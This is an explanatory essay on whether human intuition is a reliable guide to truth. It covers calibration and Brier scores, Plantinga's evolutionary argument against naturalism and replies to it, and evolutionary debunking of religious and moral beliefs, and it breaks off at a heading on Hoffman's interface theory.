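# Is Human Intuition a Reliable Guide to Truth? Evolution, Reasoning Errors and Training

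## What intuition is and how its reliability can be measured

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning and seems true. People form most of their everyday beliefs this way, such as the belief that a friend is annoyed or that a stranger's story does not make sense. Whether they are right to trust such judgements is an old question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and psychologists have studied it actively since the 1970s.

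Some philosophers question intuition's reliability, arguing that natural selection shaped the human mind for survival, so it need not be very good at finding truth. Psychologists have added to the doubt with experiments in which many well-educated people give the same wrong answer to a simple question. Yet people cross roads and run hospitals largely on quick judgement, and this usually works.

Intuition is hard to assess partly because people check their judgements with the same minds that made them. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, since Kahneman had studied error in experiments and Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people cannot tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels. They add that confidence often depends on how consistent the information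 is rather than on how good it is, so a person with a few weak clues that all point the same way can feel very sure. To find out how reliable intuition is, researchers need some measure other than the feeling of being right.

### What counts as an intuition

Intuition has no conscious steps, unlike explicit reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper reaches 408 by steps that another person can follow and correct. Intuition also differs from guessing, because when someone guesses that a coin will land heads, heads seems no truer to them than tails. Fear is not a judgement because it cannot be true or false, but it often comes with a judgement that can be, such as "that dog is dangerous".

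Perception is harder to separate from intuition, because seeing that a cup is red also takes no conscious steps and also seems true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) objects that looser definitions, which count any belief formed without conscious inference as an intuition, include beliefs from perception, memory and introspection. The usual remedy is to keep "perception" for what is present to the senses and "intuition" for judgements that go beyond it. For example, a nurse perceives that an infant is pale and intuits that the infant has an infection.

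The line between perception and intuition is partly a matter of definition, because the two may work in much the same way. Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from Herbert Simon, who studied chess players: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. The nurse does the same thing when she notices that a friend looks tired, as does a small child who can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how. Recognising a face is a borderline case. Seeing the shapes and colours is perception, but judging that this is one's cousin goes beyond them and fits the definition of an intuition.

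An intuition can also persist after a person has learned to reject the belief it produced. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and one line still looks longer to a person who has measured both. Similarly, a paradox is a set of statements that each seem true but cannot all be true, and a philosopher who has worked out which one to reject often still finds that it seems true.

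Philosophers also use "intuition" in a narrower sense, for judgements about imagined cases. The best known is Edmund Gettier's case from 1963. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but the usual intuition is that he does not *know* it, which counts against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

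The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such judgements as a different kind of thing from the nurse's hunch, but notes that philosophers disagree about what they are. Timothy Williamson, for example, finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe when he considers Gettier's case. The bigger problem for measuring reliability is probably that no later event will show whether Smith had knowledge, whereas a blood test will show whether the nurse was right.

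### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often describe intuition as a product of fast thinking, or "System 1", which is automatic, involuntary and almost effortless. They contrast it with slow thinking, or "System 2", which is deliberate and takes attention, as when someone fills in a tax form or parks in a narrow space. Slow thinking gets worse when the person has to do another demanding task at the same time.

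This is a working description, and psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems or only differences of degree. They also disagree about how often people use slow thinking to correct a first answer rather than to make excuses for it, which some experimenters study by timing first answers. Either kind of thinking can be right or wrong, and Kahneman and Klein both hold that most fast judgements are appropriate and turn out well. Skilled people also combine the two. For example, a strong chess player sees a promising move at once, then plays it through in her head to check whether it works.

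Some fast judgements come from long experience of the task. Others come from a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only part of the available information. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered the easier question of how precocious she was. The guess is wrong because early reading predicts later grades only weakly, so the best estimate is much closer to the average student's grades. Heuristics work well enough in other settings, and Tversky and Kahneman, who made them famous, said from the start that they are generally useful.

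### Reliable at what, and when?

The reliability of a way of judging is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, for a stated kind of question and under stated conditions. Reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory has no exact threshold for reliability, but the share of true beliefs must be well above one half. The entry lists "mere hunch or guesswork" among the processes that often lead to falsehood, and ordinary perception among those that mostly lead to truth.

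The reliability of an intuition depends on what it is about and the conditions in which it is formed. A woman looking at her cousin across a kitchen table will almost never be wrong about who it is. She has seen that face thousands of times, the light is good, and on the rare occasion when she mistakes one person for another, she finds out within seconds. If the cousin is at the far end of a dark railway platform, she will be right less often, even though she is judging the same face.

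In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) questioned 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, nearly all of them economists and so used to working with numbers. The men's average answer for a man's lifetime chance of dying of prostate cancer was 6%, about twice the published estimate of 2.8%. Only 22% had consulted any written information, so most were presumably going by impression. They could not have learned the figure from experience, as people learn faces, because a man would have to follow hundreds of acquaintances until they died to get a fair count.

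So "is intuition reliable?" has no single answer. Another difficulty is what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that the process behind a belief can be described more or less broadly. When Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that he sees a maple tree, the process can be described as perception, as vision, or as visual recognition of a tree in good light. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, with a different share of true ones. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between them. One proposal is to include only details that affect the psychological process, such as the lighting but not the colour of Smith's socks.

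Researchers can learn a lot about reliability without solving the problem. In Goldman's example, a woman called Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and a friend who watches her can conclude that her method is fairly reliable without being able to describe it. Experiments on judgement similarly score many answers to one sort of question. The score holds only for that sort of question, so anyone who applies it to intuition in general needs a further argument.

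### Accuracy, calibration and consistency

The simplest way to score judgements is to count how many turn out to be correct. But this count doesn't distinguish "probably" from "certainly", which matters because much of the harm from bad judgement comes from misplaced certainty.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that turn out true. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who often says she is 80% sure. If 80% of those statements are true, she is well calibrated. If only 70% are, she is overconfident, and if 95% are, she is underconfident. To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and plot each group's confidence against the share that was correct. They need many answers because a single wrong one doesn't show that someone is overconfident.

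People can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* surveyed hospital doctors in training, who got 80.9% of the items right but claimed confidence in only 64.2% of their answers. They were still more accurate when they felt confident, getting 90.8% of those items right and 63.3% of the rest. This slightly qualifies the warning from Kahneman and Klein, because confidence can be a fair clue to accuracy on material that people have studied, even though it doesn't prove that an answer is right.

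The choice of questions also matters. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which many people answer confidently but wrongly. A test that happens to include a few such questions can make almost anyone look overconfident.

Good calibration is not enough by itself. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score takes both matters into account. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in 1950, and in the form now common it is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

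Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone makes three forecasts of rain:

| Stated chance of rain | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | rain | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | dry | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | dry | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.54, and a third of that is 0.18. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (The original version, in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.)

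Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the gap between forecast and outcome leaves the forecaster no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if she claims rain is certain. Without squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so she would do better by claiming certainty.

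Kolassa also splits the score into three parts. The score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus an amount that depends only on how unpredictable the events were. In his example of 64 forecasts, the three parts are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, for a total of about 0.199. Most of that score reflects the difficulty of the questions, so it makes little sense to compare two people's Brier scores unless they forecast the same things.

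A different standard is consistency, which means that a person's beliefs fit together under the rules of logic and probability. An experimenter can test for it without knowing the facts, but a consistent person can still be wrong. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain in the Atacama desert tomorrow and a 10% chance of a dry day has probabilities that add up properly, though the chance of rain is far too high. An inconsistent person must be wrong somewhere, but perhaps not by much. In a place where it rains on 70% of days, someone who says 65% for rain and 40% for dry is inconsistent, because the two add up to 105%, yet is still far closer than someone who says 10% and 90%.

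Berg and colleagues looked for a link between the two standards among their economists. They asked how likely a man with prostate cancer is to test positive, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have the cancer. Given how common the cancer and positive tests are, probability theory fixes the ratio between the two answers. Economists whose answers matched this ratio were no more accurate about the risks of the disease than the others, and if anything slightly less. The sample was large enough to give a 97% chance of detecting a moderate correlation. The result is a reason not to assume that consistency brings accuracy, but one survey on one medical topic cannot show that it never helps. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue more broadly that there is little evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off. Gerd Gigerenzer, a leading critic of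 the research on errors, co-wrote both papers.

The same dispute explains why "bias" and "error" need separate meanings. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in judgement, and it counts as an error only against a stated standard. Gigerenzer (2024) complains in *The rationality wars* that when people's answers departed from logic or probability theory, psychologists blamed the people and never asked whether the standard suited the task. He describes himself as a contestant in the dispute, and some of the biases he has in mind are also errors by the plainer standard of whether predictions match outcomes. Anyone who predicted the grades of a thousand early readers the way most people predict Julie's would be further off than someone who guessed closer to the average. Still, when a report of an experiment uses the word "bias", it is worth asking what the experimenters counted as the right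 answer, and why.

Researchers often compare two groups, such as people with and without training, using an effect size (d or g). This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If trained people average 60 points on a test and untrained people 55, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.5.

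## Philosophical arguments: would natural selection produce true beliefs?

Natural selection preserves whatever raises fitness, which is an organism's expected success in surviving and leaving offspring. A false belief might raise fitness as well as a true one, so some philosophers see little reason to expect evolved minds to be reliable.

In an 1881 letter to William Graham, Charles Darwin described a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals have any value. "Would any one trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind," he asked. He was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions rather than everyday beliefs, such as that the teapot is in the cupboard. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga credits this point to Evan Fales and Omar Mirza.

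The American philosopher W. V. Quine took a more hopeful view in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*. He remarked that creatures whose inductions (inferences from cases they have met to cases they have not) are regularly wrong tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors should have inherited fairly good habits of expectation. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating a red berry but still expects the next one to be safe will probably not live long. The argument is plausible for beliefs about food, but it gives much less reason to trust intuitions about the age of the universe, because mistakes about that did not affect whether our ancestors survived.

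### Plantinga's argument

Plantinga turned Darwin's doubt into an argument against naturalism, the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He concludes that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including those two. He doesn't object to evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided. The early steps of the argument matter even to people with no interest in the dispute about God, because they concern whether unguided selection would make minds reliable.

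He writes R for the claim that human cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reason, are reliable, meaning that the great majority of beliefs they produce are true. N stands for naturalism and E for the current theory of evolution. He first claims that P(R | N and E), the probability of R given N and E, is either low or impossible to estimate ("inscrutable").

The claim starts from the fact that selection acts on behaviour. A gazelle that runs from a cheetah survives whatever it believes about the cheetah, so a belief can affect survival only through what the animal does. Plantinga therefore asks how belief and behaviour might be related in a population of creatures much like us on another planet. He finds four possibilities:

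1. Beliefs do not cause behaviour. Nerve impulses move the body, and beliefs accompany them as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive without driving it.
2. Beliefs cause behaviour, but not because of their content. If a belief is a structure in the brain, it has electrical and chemical properties as well as a content, such as "there is a tiger", and perhaps only the electrical and chemical properties move the muscles. A singer's loud note can break a glass in the same way, whatever the words of the song mean.
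3. The content of beliefs does affect behaviour, but for the worse, so the creatures would be better off without beliefs.
4. The content of beliefs affects behaviour and helps the creatures survive, as common sense supposes.

In the first two cases, whether a belief is true makes no difference to what a creature does, so selection cannot favour true beliefs. Plantinga sets the third aside as very unlikely. He argues that even the fourth does not guarantee mostly true beliefs, because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. His example is Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a hungry tiger. Paul will run if he sees the danger and wants to live. He will also run if he wants to pet the tiger and believes running away is the best way to pet it, or if he thinks the tiger is the signal to start a race.

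Plantinga admits that it is harder to see how *most* of Paul's beliefs could be false and still useful. He suggests that Paul might make one mistake everywhere, such as thinking that all plants and animals are witches. Every belief he has about them would then take the form "that witch is so-and-so". If there are no witches, all of these beliefs are false, yet Paul gets along as well as anyone. The example is weaker than it looks, because Paul is still right about where each thing is, how big it is and whether it is coming closer, and those parts of his beliefs keep him alive.

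Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable, but he does offer rough figures. Let C be the possibility that content affects behaviour. Then, leaving out the third case:

P(R | N and E) = P(R | N, E and C) × P(C | N and E) + P(R | N, E and not C) × P(not C | N and E)

| | How likely this is | Chance of reliable faculties if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content affects behaviour | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
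| Content has no effect on behaviour | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | 0.41 |

Plantinga says that other people could choose quite different figures without changing the result much. But one of his own alternatives gives the two rows equal weight, which raises the total to 0.55 and makes reliable faculties more likely than not. Someone 95% sure that content affects behaviour would get about 0.87. He grants the 0.9 in the first row "to concede as much as possible to the opposition", so on these figures the result depends nearly entirely on whether the content of a belief can affect what a creature does.

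### Does the content of a belief matter?

Plantinga finds it very hard to see how a belief's content could have any effect if the belief is just a structure in the brain. It seems to him that the same structure would send the same signals to the muscles even if it had a different content. One objection is that the structure could not have had a different content, because having a certain content is the same thing as having certain physical properties. In that case, content causes behaviour whenever those properties do.

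He replies that truth still drops out. The physical properties cause the useful behaviour, and they would cause it whether the content that comes with them happened to be true or false. So the chance that any given belief is true is about one half. He then imagines a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs and says that it is reliable only if at least three-quarters of them are true. The probability of this is the same as that of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin:

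P(at least 750 true) = Σ (1000 choose k) × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, for k from 750 to 1,000

This comes to less than 10⁻⁵⁸. The arithmetic is right, but the result holds only if two assumptions are both true. The first is that each belief has a 0.5 chance of being true. If the chance is 0.8 instead, the probability that at least 750 are true is above 0.999.

The second assumption is that whether one of a creature's beliefs is true is independent of whether its others are. Suppose that half of all creatures have good brains, which get 90% of things right, and half have bad brains, which get 10% right. For a creature picked at random, the chance that any one belief is true is still one half. But the chance that at least 750 of its 1,000 beliefs are true is also about one half, because it depends almost entirely on which sort of brain the creature has. Real beliefs are more like this than like coin tosses,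 because a person forms thousands of them with the same pair of eyes, and if the eyes are good, most of those beliefs will be true.

In *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, Marques Segundo (2023) rejects the assumption that a belief has a half chance of being true. He says that a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it usually produces the belief when the belief is true and seldom produces it when it is false. Suppose half of the strange creatures an animal meets are predators. If the animal forms the belief "predator" for 95% of the predators and 5% of the harmless creatures, that belief will be true 95% of the time. It will be true only half the time if the animal forms it equally often for predators and harmless creatures. Such an animal is unreliable by definition, so anyone who starts from the half chance has already assumed the unreliability that the argument should prove.

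Marques Segundo also objects that Plantinga measures reliability by multiplying probabilities. By that method, a mathematician with ten theorems, each as likely to be right as wrong, has about a 0.001 chance of being right about all ten and would seem very unreliable. This second objection doesn't apply to the calculation above, which requires only three-quarters of the beliefs to be true. Plantinga can also answer the first objection, because he derives the probability of one-half from his claim that truth has no bearing on whether a belief is useful. If that claim is right, the probability is fair, so the dispute is again about the content of beliefs.

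Probably the best reply to Plantinga concerns how a brain state gets its content. A state is plausibly the belief that there is water *at the stream*, rather than on the hill, partly because it tends to send a thirsty animal to the stream. If so, the animals that selection favours, those that go where the water is, will have true beliefs, even if brain chemistry alone moves their legs. Secular Frontier's *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted* makes this argument, and adds that it needs only some conceptual link between content and behaviour, not a complete definition of one in terms of the other.

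Several philosophers have developed theories of this kind. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism Defeated*, the reviewer of a book of eleven critical essays with Plantinga's replies thought that Ruth Millikan's work was missing. Millikan explains how a belief's truth can help produce behaviour. Plantinga later considered her theory and several others and, according to Skeptic Ink (2010), argues that none of them makes reliable faculties likely. Philosophers still don't agree on what gives a belief its content. Plantinga can fairly ask naturalists for an explanation, but the lack of one is a poor reason to put the chance that content matters as low as 0.3.

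### Which minds could selection choose from?

Even if false beliefs could serve a creature as well as true ones, they would not necessarily be likely to evolve, because natural selection can act only on variants that actually arise. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, illustrate this with zebras. Machine guns would protect zebras from lions better than running does, but no ancestral zebra had one. Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that systems of useful false belief, such as Paul's belief in witches, were ever among the available variants.

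Plantinga answered this in 2003. According to Nunley's *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2005), he replied that whenever a true belief is available to a creature, so is a false one, so unreliable minds had nearly as good a chance as reliable ones of arising and competing under natural selection. If nobody can estimate that chance, the probability of R is inscrutable, which supports his argument equally well.

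The reply seems to overlook how unlikely a brain is to produce the right false belief in every situation, even though there is one to match every true belief. Paul's mistaken belief about petting the tiger saves him only because it happens to fit his strange desire. He would need a different lucky pairing of belief and desire for the river, for the poisonous mushroom and for every other danger he meets. Someone who knows where the tiger is and wants to live can avoid it without such luck.

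Fitelson and Sober also find a mistake in Plantinga's reasoning about behaviour. If two sets of beliefs produce equally useful behaviour, the fact that one set is true gives it no further advantage. Plantinga concludes that selection is as likely to produce false beliefs as true ones. This doesn't follow, because true beliefs may produce useful behaviour more often. Fitelson and Sober use a barometer as an analogy. Someone who already knows that a storm is coming learns nothing more about the chance of rain from a low reading, but rain is still more likely when the barometer is low.

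Marques Segundo makes a related objection to Plantinga's method. A biologist who wanted to show that selection favours unreliable minds would compare creatures with different degrees of reliability, say 90%, 50% and less than 50%, and work out the advantages and disadvantages of each. He allows that selection might favour the unreliable mind, for example if accuracy used too much energy. But Plantinga offers no such model and points only to the possibility that a creature could survive with false beliefs. This doesn't show that human minds are probably unreliable, just as the possibility of surviving without colour vision doesn't show that humans probably lack it.

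### From a low probability to a reason for doubt

Plantinga next argues that a naturalist who sees that P(R | N and E) is low or inscrutable has a defeater for R, a reason that removes her justification for believing it. Critics challenge this step because improbable things happen all the time. Fitelson and Sober note that the chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full pack is 1 in 52, but a person who draws it has no reason to doubt that she drew it or to conclude that the pack was abnormal.

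Plantinga agrees that a low probability is not always a defeater, but he thinks it is one when it concerns the origin of a source of information. He argues from the example of buying a thermometer and then learning that the factory's owner hates technology and makes at least some of his instruments faulty. You couldn't say how likely yours is to work, but you would stop relying on it.

Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, replies with an example in which he has used a telephone for years without trouble and then learns that nearly all the phones from the same company are unreliable. The sensible conclusion is that he got a good one. Unlike the owner of the new thermometer, he had good grounds for trusting the phone before he heard about the company. Merricks says that everyone, including people who later become naturalists, starts with good grounds for trusting their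 own faculties.

The telephone example may not settle the matter either. Merricks knows that his phone works because he remembers years of successful calls, and nobody has questioned his memory. Someone who doubts all her faculties has nothing left to check them with. Plantinga presses this point in *It's No Illusion!*, a reply to the philosopher William Talbott. He imagines a drug that makes memory, perception and reasoning unreliable in 95% of the people who take it. The other 5% have a gene that protects them. A man who has taken the drug then seems to get a call from his doctor, who says that he has the gene. Plantinga thinks the man should not believe it, because someone with a ruined mind might imagine such a call.

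That seems right about the drug, but in the story somebody has established that it ruins 95% of minds. Nobody has surveyed evolved minds, so the claim that most of them are unreliable rests only on the disputed argument about content. The comparison shows how serious the doubt would be if that argument worked, but it is not evidence that the argument works.

Plantinga often relies on the claim that the probability is inscrutable rather than low. The philosopher Paul Draper, who debated him in print in 2007, accepts that naturalists could not trust their faculties if the probability were low, but he thinks it is not low. He objects that the weaker claim, that the probability is low *or* inscrutable, is easier to defend but does not lead to Plantinga's conclusion. Fitelson and Sober similarly point out that most people who accept the theory of relativity have no idea how probable it is given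 that birds fly, and that this is no reason to give it up. The faulty thermometer is a different case, because its buyer knows that the maker sabotages his instruments and so has more than ignorance as a reason to distrust it.

A person can also doubt R, the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, without doubting everything. Fitelson and Sober observe that she could lose her grounds for thinking that at least 90% of her beliefs are true and still have grounds for thinking that at least half are. They prefer to divide R into claims about particular subjects, since people are very reliable about some things and poor at others. Plantinga's principle is that anyone with an undefeated reason to doubt a source should doubt whatever comes from that source alone. This is reasonable for a broken thermometer, but it fits less well with a mind that has many sources, some much better than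 others.

### Can anyone attack or defend all our faculties at once?

The last step of the argument is that believing in both naturalism and evolution is self-defeating. If a naturalist has a reason to doubt everything her faculties produce, she has a reason to doubt naturalism and evolution, because she formed those beliefs with the same faculties. She cannot argue her way out of this doubt, because any argument would rely on those faculties.

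Plantinga's attack faces the same difficulty, because it relies on premises about brains and natural selection, the rules of probability, and the reader's memory of the earlier steps. Any argument against all our faculties has to rely on some of them. Plantinga (2000) accepts this in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* and says that the reason for doubting our faculties is also a reason to doubt itself. He doesn't think this solves the naturalist's problem, and he seems to be right. If a witness testifies that everything he says is a lie, a listener can see a problem with his testimony without believing him. An argument can likewise expose a conflict among a person's beliefs without having independent support. But a naturalist who thinks that evolution probably *would* produce reliable faculties has no such conflict.

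It also seems impossible to defend the reliability of our faculties without circularity. Plantinga quotes Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who said that if a man's honesty were in question, it would be ridiculous to ask him whether he was honest. Any argument that our faculties are reliable has a similar problem, because it relies on those faculties. O'Connor, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism?*, holds that it is still reasonable to suppose they are basically reliable, even though there is arguably no non-circular evidence for this. Reid thought so too. He replied to sceptics who trusted reason, but demanded a reasoned justification for trusting the senses, that the two "came both out of the same shop", so it was arbitrary to trust only one.

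Believers in God are in the same position, according to Fitelson and Sober. A theist who says that our minds were designed by a God who does not deceive us came to believe this using the mind whose reliability is in question. Plantinga replies to such objections that nobody can prove their mind is reliable, but the naturalist has a positive reason to doubt it and the theist does not. They differ in this way if and only if P(R | N and E) is low.

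Using our faculties to check one another is circular, so it cannot prove that they are reliable, but it can expose errors. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so at least one of the two senses must be wrong. If sight, touch and memory produced beliefs at random, they would constantly disagree, but they mostly agree. Their agreement is evidence against random error, but not against error that is consistent across the faculties.

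Talbott thinks that a woman who has taken the drug can gain some assurance from noticing that her memories and experiences fit together. Plantinga answers that her chance of being reliable stays at about 5%. He is right if damaged minds seem just as orderly to their owners as healthy ones do. Suppose instead that all healthy minds seem orderly, but only one damaged mind in a hundred does. Then among 10,000 people who took the drug, 500 healthy people and 95 damaged ones would find their minds orderly, so a person who did would have about an 84% chance of being healthy. The answer therefore depends on what sort of damage the drug does, which the people who took it would have trouble finding out.

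### Testing one kind of belief at a time

Doubts about a single kind of belief avoid most of this difficulty, because the doubter can still rely on the rest of her mind. Philosophers raise such doubts with debunking arguments, which are meant to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. Suppose a woman is sure that a certain horse will win, then remembers that she got the idea from a dream. The horse may still win, but she no longer has any reason to think so.

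Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, take the general form of a debunking argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. The first premise gives the cause of someone's belief. The second is that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it would produce the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Mirza (2008) suggests that Plantinga's argument is stronger when it rests on a characteristic of the process that made our faculties rather than on an inference from a probability. On that reading, it closely resembles a debunking argument against all beliefs at once.

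To decide which beliefs evolution gives us reason to doubt, Wilkins and Griffiths ask whether the best explanation of why a kind of belief helped our ancestors has to mention that the beliefs were true. If it does, they say there is a "Milvian bridge" between truth and success, named after the battle in 312 that Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true.

Beliefs about **everyday objects** pass the test. A person who believes there is a hole in the path steps round it, and this helps her because there is a hole. Wilkins and Griffiths think it is a confusion to say that selection favours fitness instead of truth. Some frogs, for example, signal by waving a leg. A biologist can sensibly ask whether this evolved because it is silent or because it works beside a noisy stream. It makes no sense to ask whether it evolved because it works there or because it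 raises fitness, since working there is how it raises fitness. Having true beliefs can raise fitness in the same way.

They add that the human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its oxygen. An organ that uses so much energy must do something useful, and they find it hard to see what that could be other than tracking the truth. Nunley, answering a similar argument, objects that the brain's energy use shows only that the brain is useful. It might need to be large to control complicated behaviour, but it doesn't follow that beliefs help control that behaviour. A useful brain can have properties that don't affect behaviour, such as being grey. So the case for trusting everyday beliefs rests mainly on examples like the hole in the path, where it is hard to explain people's success unless their beliefs are true.

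Wilkins and Griffiths do not expect evolved minds to be right about everything. Accuracy takes energy that an animal could use to produce young, and an animal that must act before it is certain will make some mistakes. They conclude that organisms get as much relevant truth as these limits allow. Other researchers dispute even this. Their arguments include a theorem that perception tuned to fitness outcompetes accurate perception, and models in which false beliefs are advantageous because some errors do more harm than others.

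The test also leaves out most of what people learn. Natural selection gave people a general ability to learn from experience, and they used it to acquire specific intuitions, such as a nurse's sense that an infant has an infection or economists' estimates of cancer risk. How reliable a learned intuition is depends on whether the experience was good enough to learn from, and we can't determine that from arguments about evolution.

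**Scientific theories** get no direct support from natural selection, because our ancestors didn't need to understand quantum mechanics to survive. Wilkins and Griffiths offer an indirect argument for trusting them. People can use their everyday abilities to check measurements and compare predictions with results, and so discover where their first impressions are wrong. Nunley doubts that this is enough, because a horse may also have accurate perceptions and correct its mistakes, and because some philosophers who trust perception completely still deny that successful theories are true. But the second point is an old dispute about science in general and has little to do with evolution.

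**Religious beliefs** fail the test. In one leading account, people evolved a tendency to assume that someone caused an event, because mistaking the wind for an enemy is safer than the reverse. In another, demanding religious practices helped people show their loyalty to a group. Neither account assumes anything about whether a god exists. Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that people would hold religious beliefs even if those beliefs were all false. They add that this doesn't disprove religion, because believers may have independent reasons for their beliefs.

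The philosopher Helen De Cruz, in Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?*, thinks that if the argument works against religion, it works equally well against the belief that other people have minds, or that one has hands. Her opponents can reply with the example of the hole in the path. She could answer that they learned about holes and evolution by trusting the everyday beliefs they are now defending. That is true, but this general circularity affects every belief alike, so it gives no special reason to doubt or trust any one of them.

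### Morality and Street's dilemma

Moral beliefs are the hardest case, and many are intuitions in the sense used here. Most people feel immediately that it is wrong to abandon a child. Darwin supposed that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Evolutionary accounts of morality explain such feelings by their effects on survival and cooperation. Wilkins and Griffiths note that these accounts don't mention ancestors who did better because they detected moral facts.

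Sharon Street gave the best-known version of this argument in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. She begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, nearly everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers. She then asks realists whether this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in.

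If there is no relation, selection has influenced our values regardless of whether they were true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by a remarkable coincidence.

If there is a relation, realists need to explain it, and the natural explanation is that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler account does better. Parents who felt they ought to look after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. This is so whether or not there is an independent truth about what parents ought to do, so adding such truths to the account explains nothing more.

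Street gives up moral realism rather than conclude that all moral beliefs are unjustified. She holds that moral truth depends in some way on what people value. Wilkins and Griffiths similarly conclude that the argument threatens strong forms of moral realism but not other views of morality.

The main realist reply, which David Enoch and others developed, is that moral beliefs can be related to moral truths even if nobody's ancestors ever detected a moral truth. Selection pushed people towards valuing whatever helps them and their families survive. If survival is generally good, selection therefore pushed them towards valuing things that really are good, although the goodness played no part in the process. The match between moral belief and moral truth would then be no coincidence, because both are connected with survival.

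Critics object that this reply assumes a moral belief, that survival is good, when the question was whether to trust moral beliefs at all. Realists can answer that every defence of perception relies on perception, and that holding morality to a stricter standard is unfair. This answer has some force, but the two cases are not quite alike. A species that was badly wrong about the position of trees would keep walking into them, but a moral error may not be exposed in this way. Darwin's bee-people could defend their own morality as realists do, by saying that the good of the hive is what matters, that selection made them value it, and that their sense of duty about killing brothers is therefore reliable. Realists would say that the bee-people started from a false belief, which may be so, but neither side could show the other its mistake.

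## Mathematical models and simulations: does accurate perception survive selection?

Marques Segundo complained that Plantinga offers no model comparing creatures with different degrees of reliability. Such models do exist for perception. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has built several with his colleagues and concludes from them that natural selection drives accurate perception to extinction. Other researchers have changed one or two assumptions in the same models and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

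The dispute is about veridical perception, which preserves the real structure of things, such as the order of quantities. Someone who correctly sees which of three sticks is shortest and which is longest perceives their lengths veridically in this sense, even if she would misjudge every length in centimetres.

### Hoffman's interface theory

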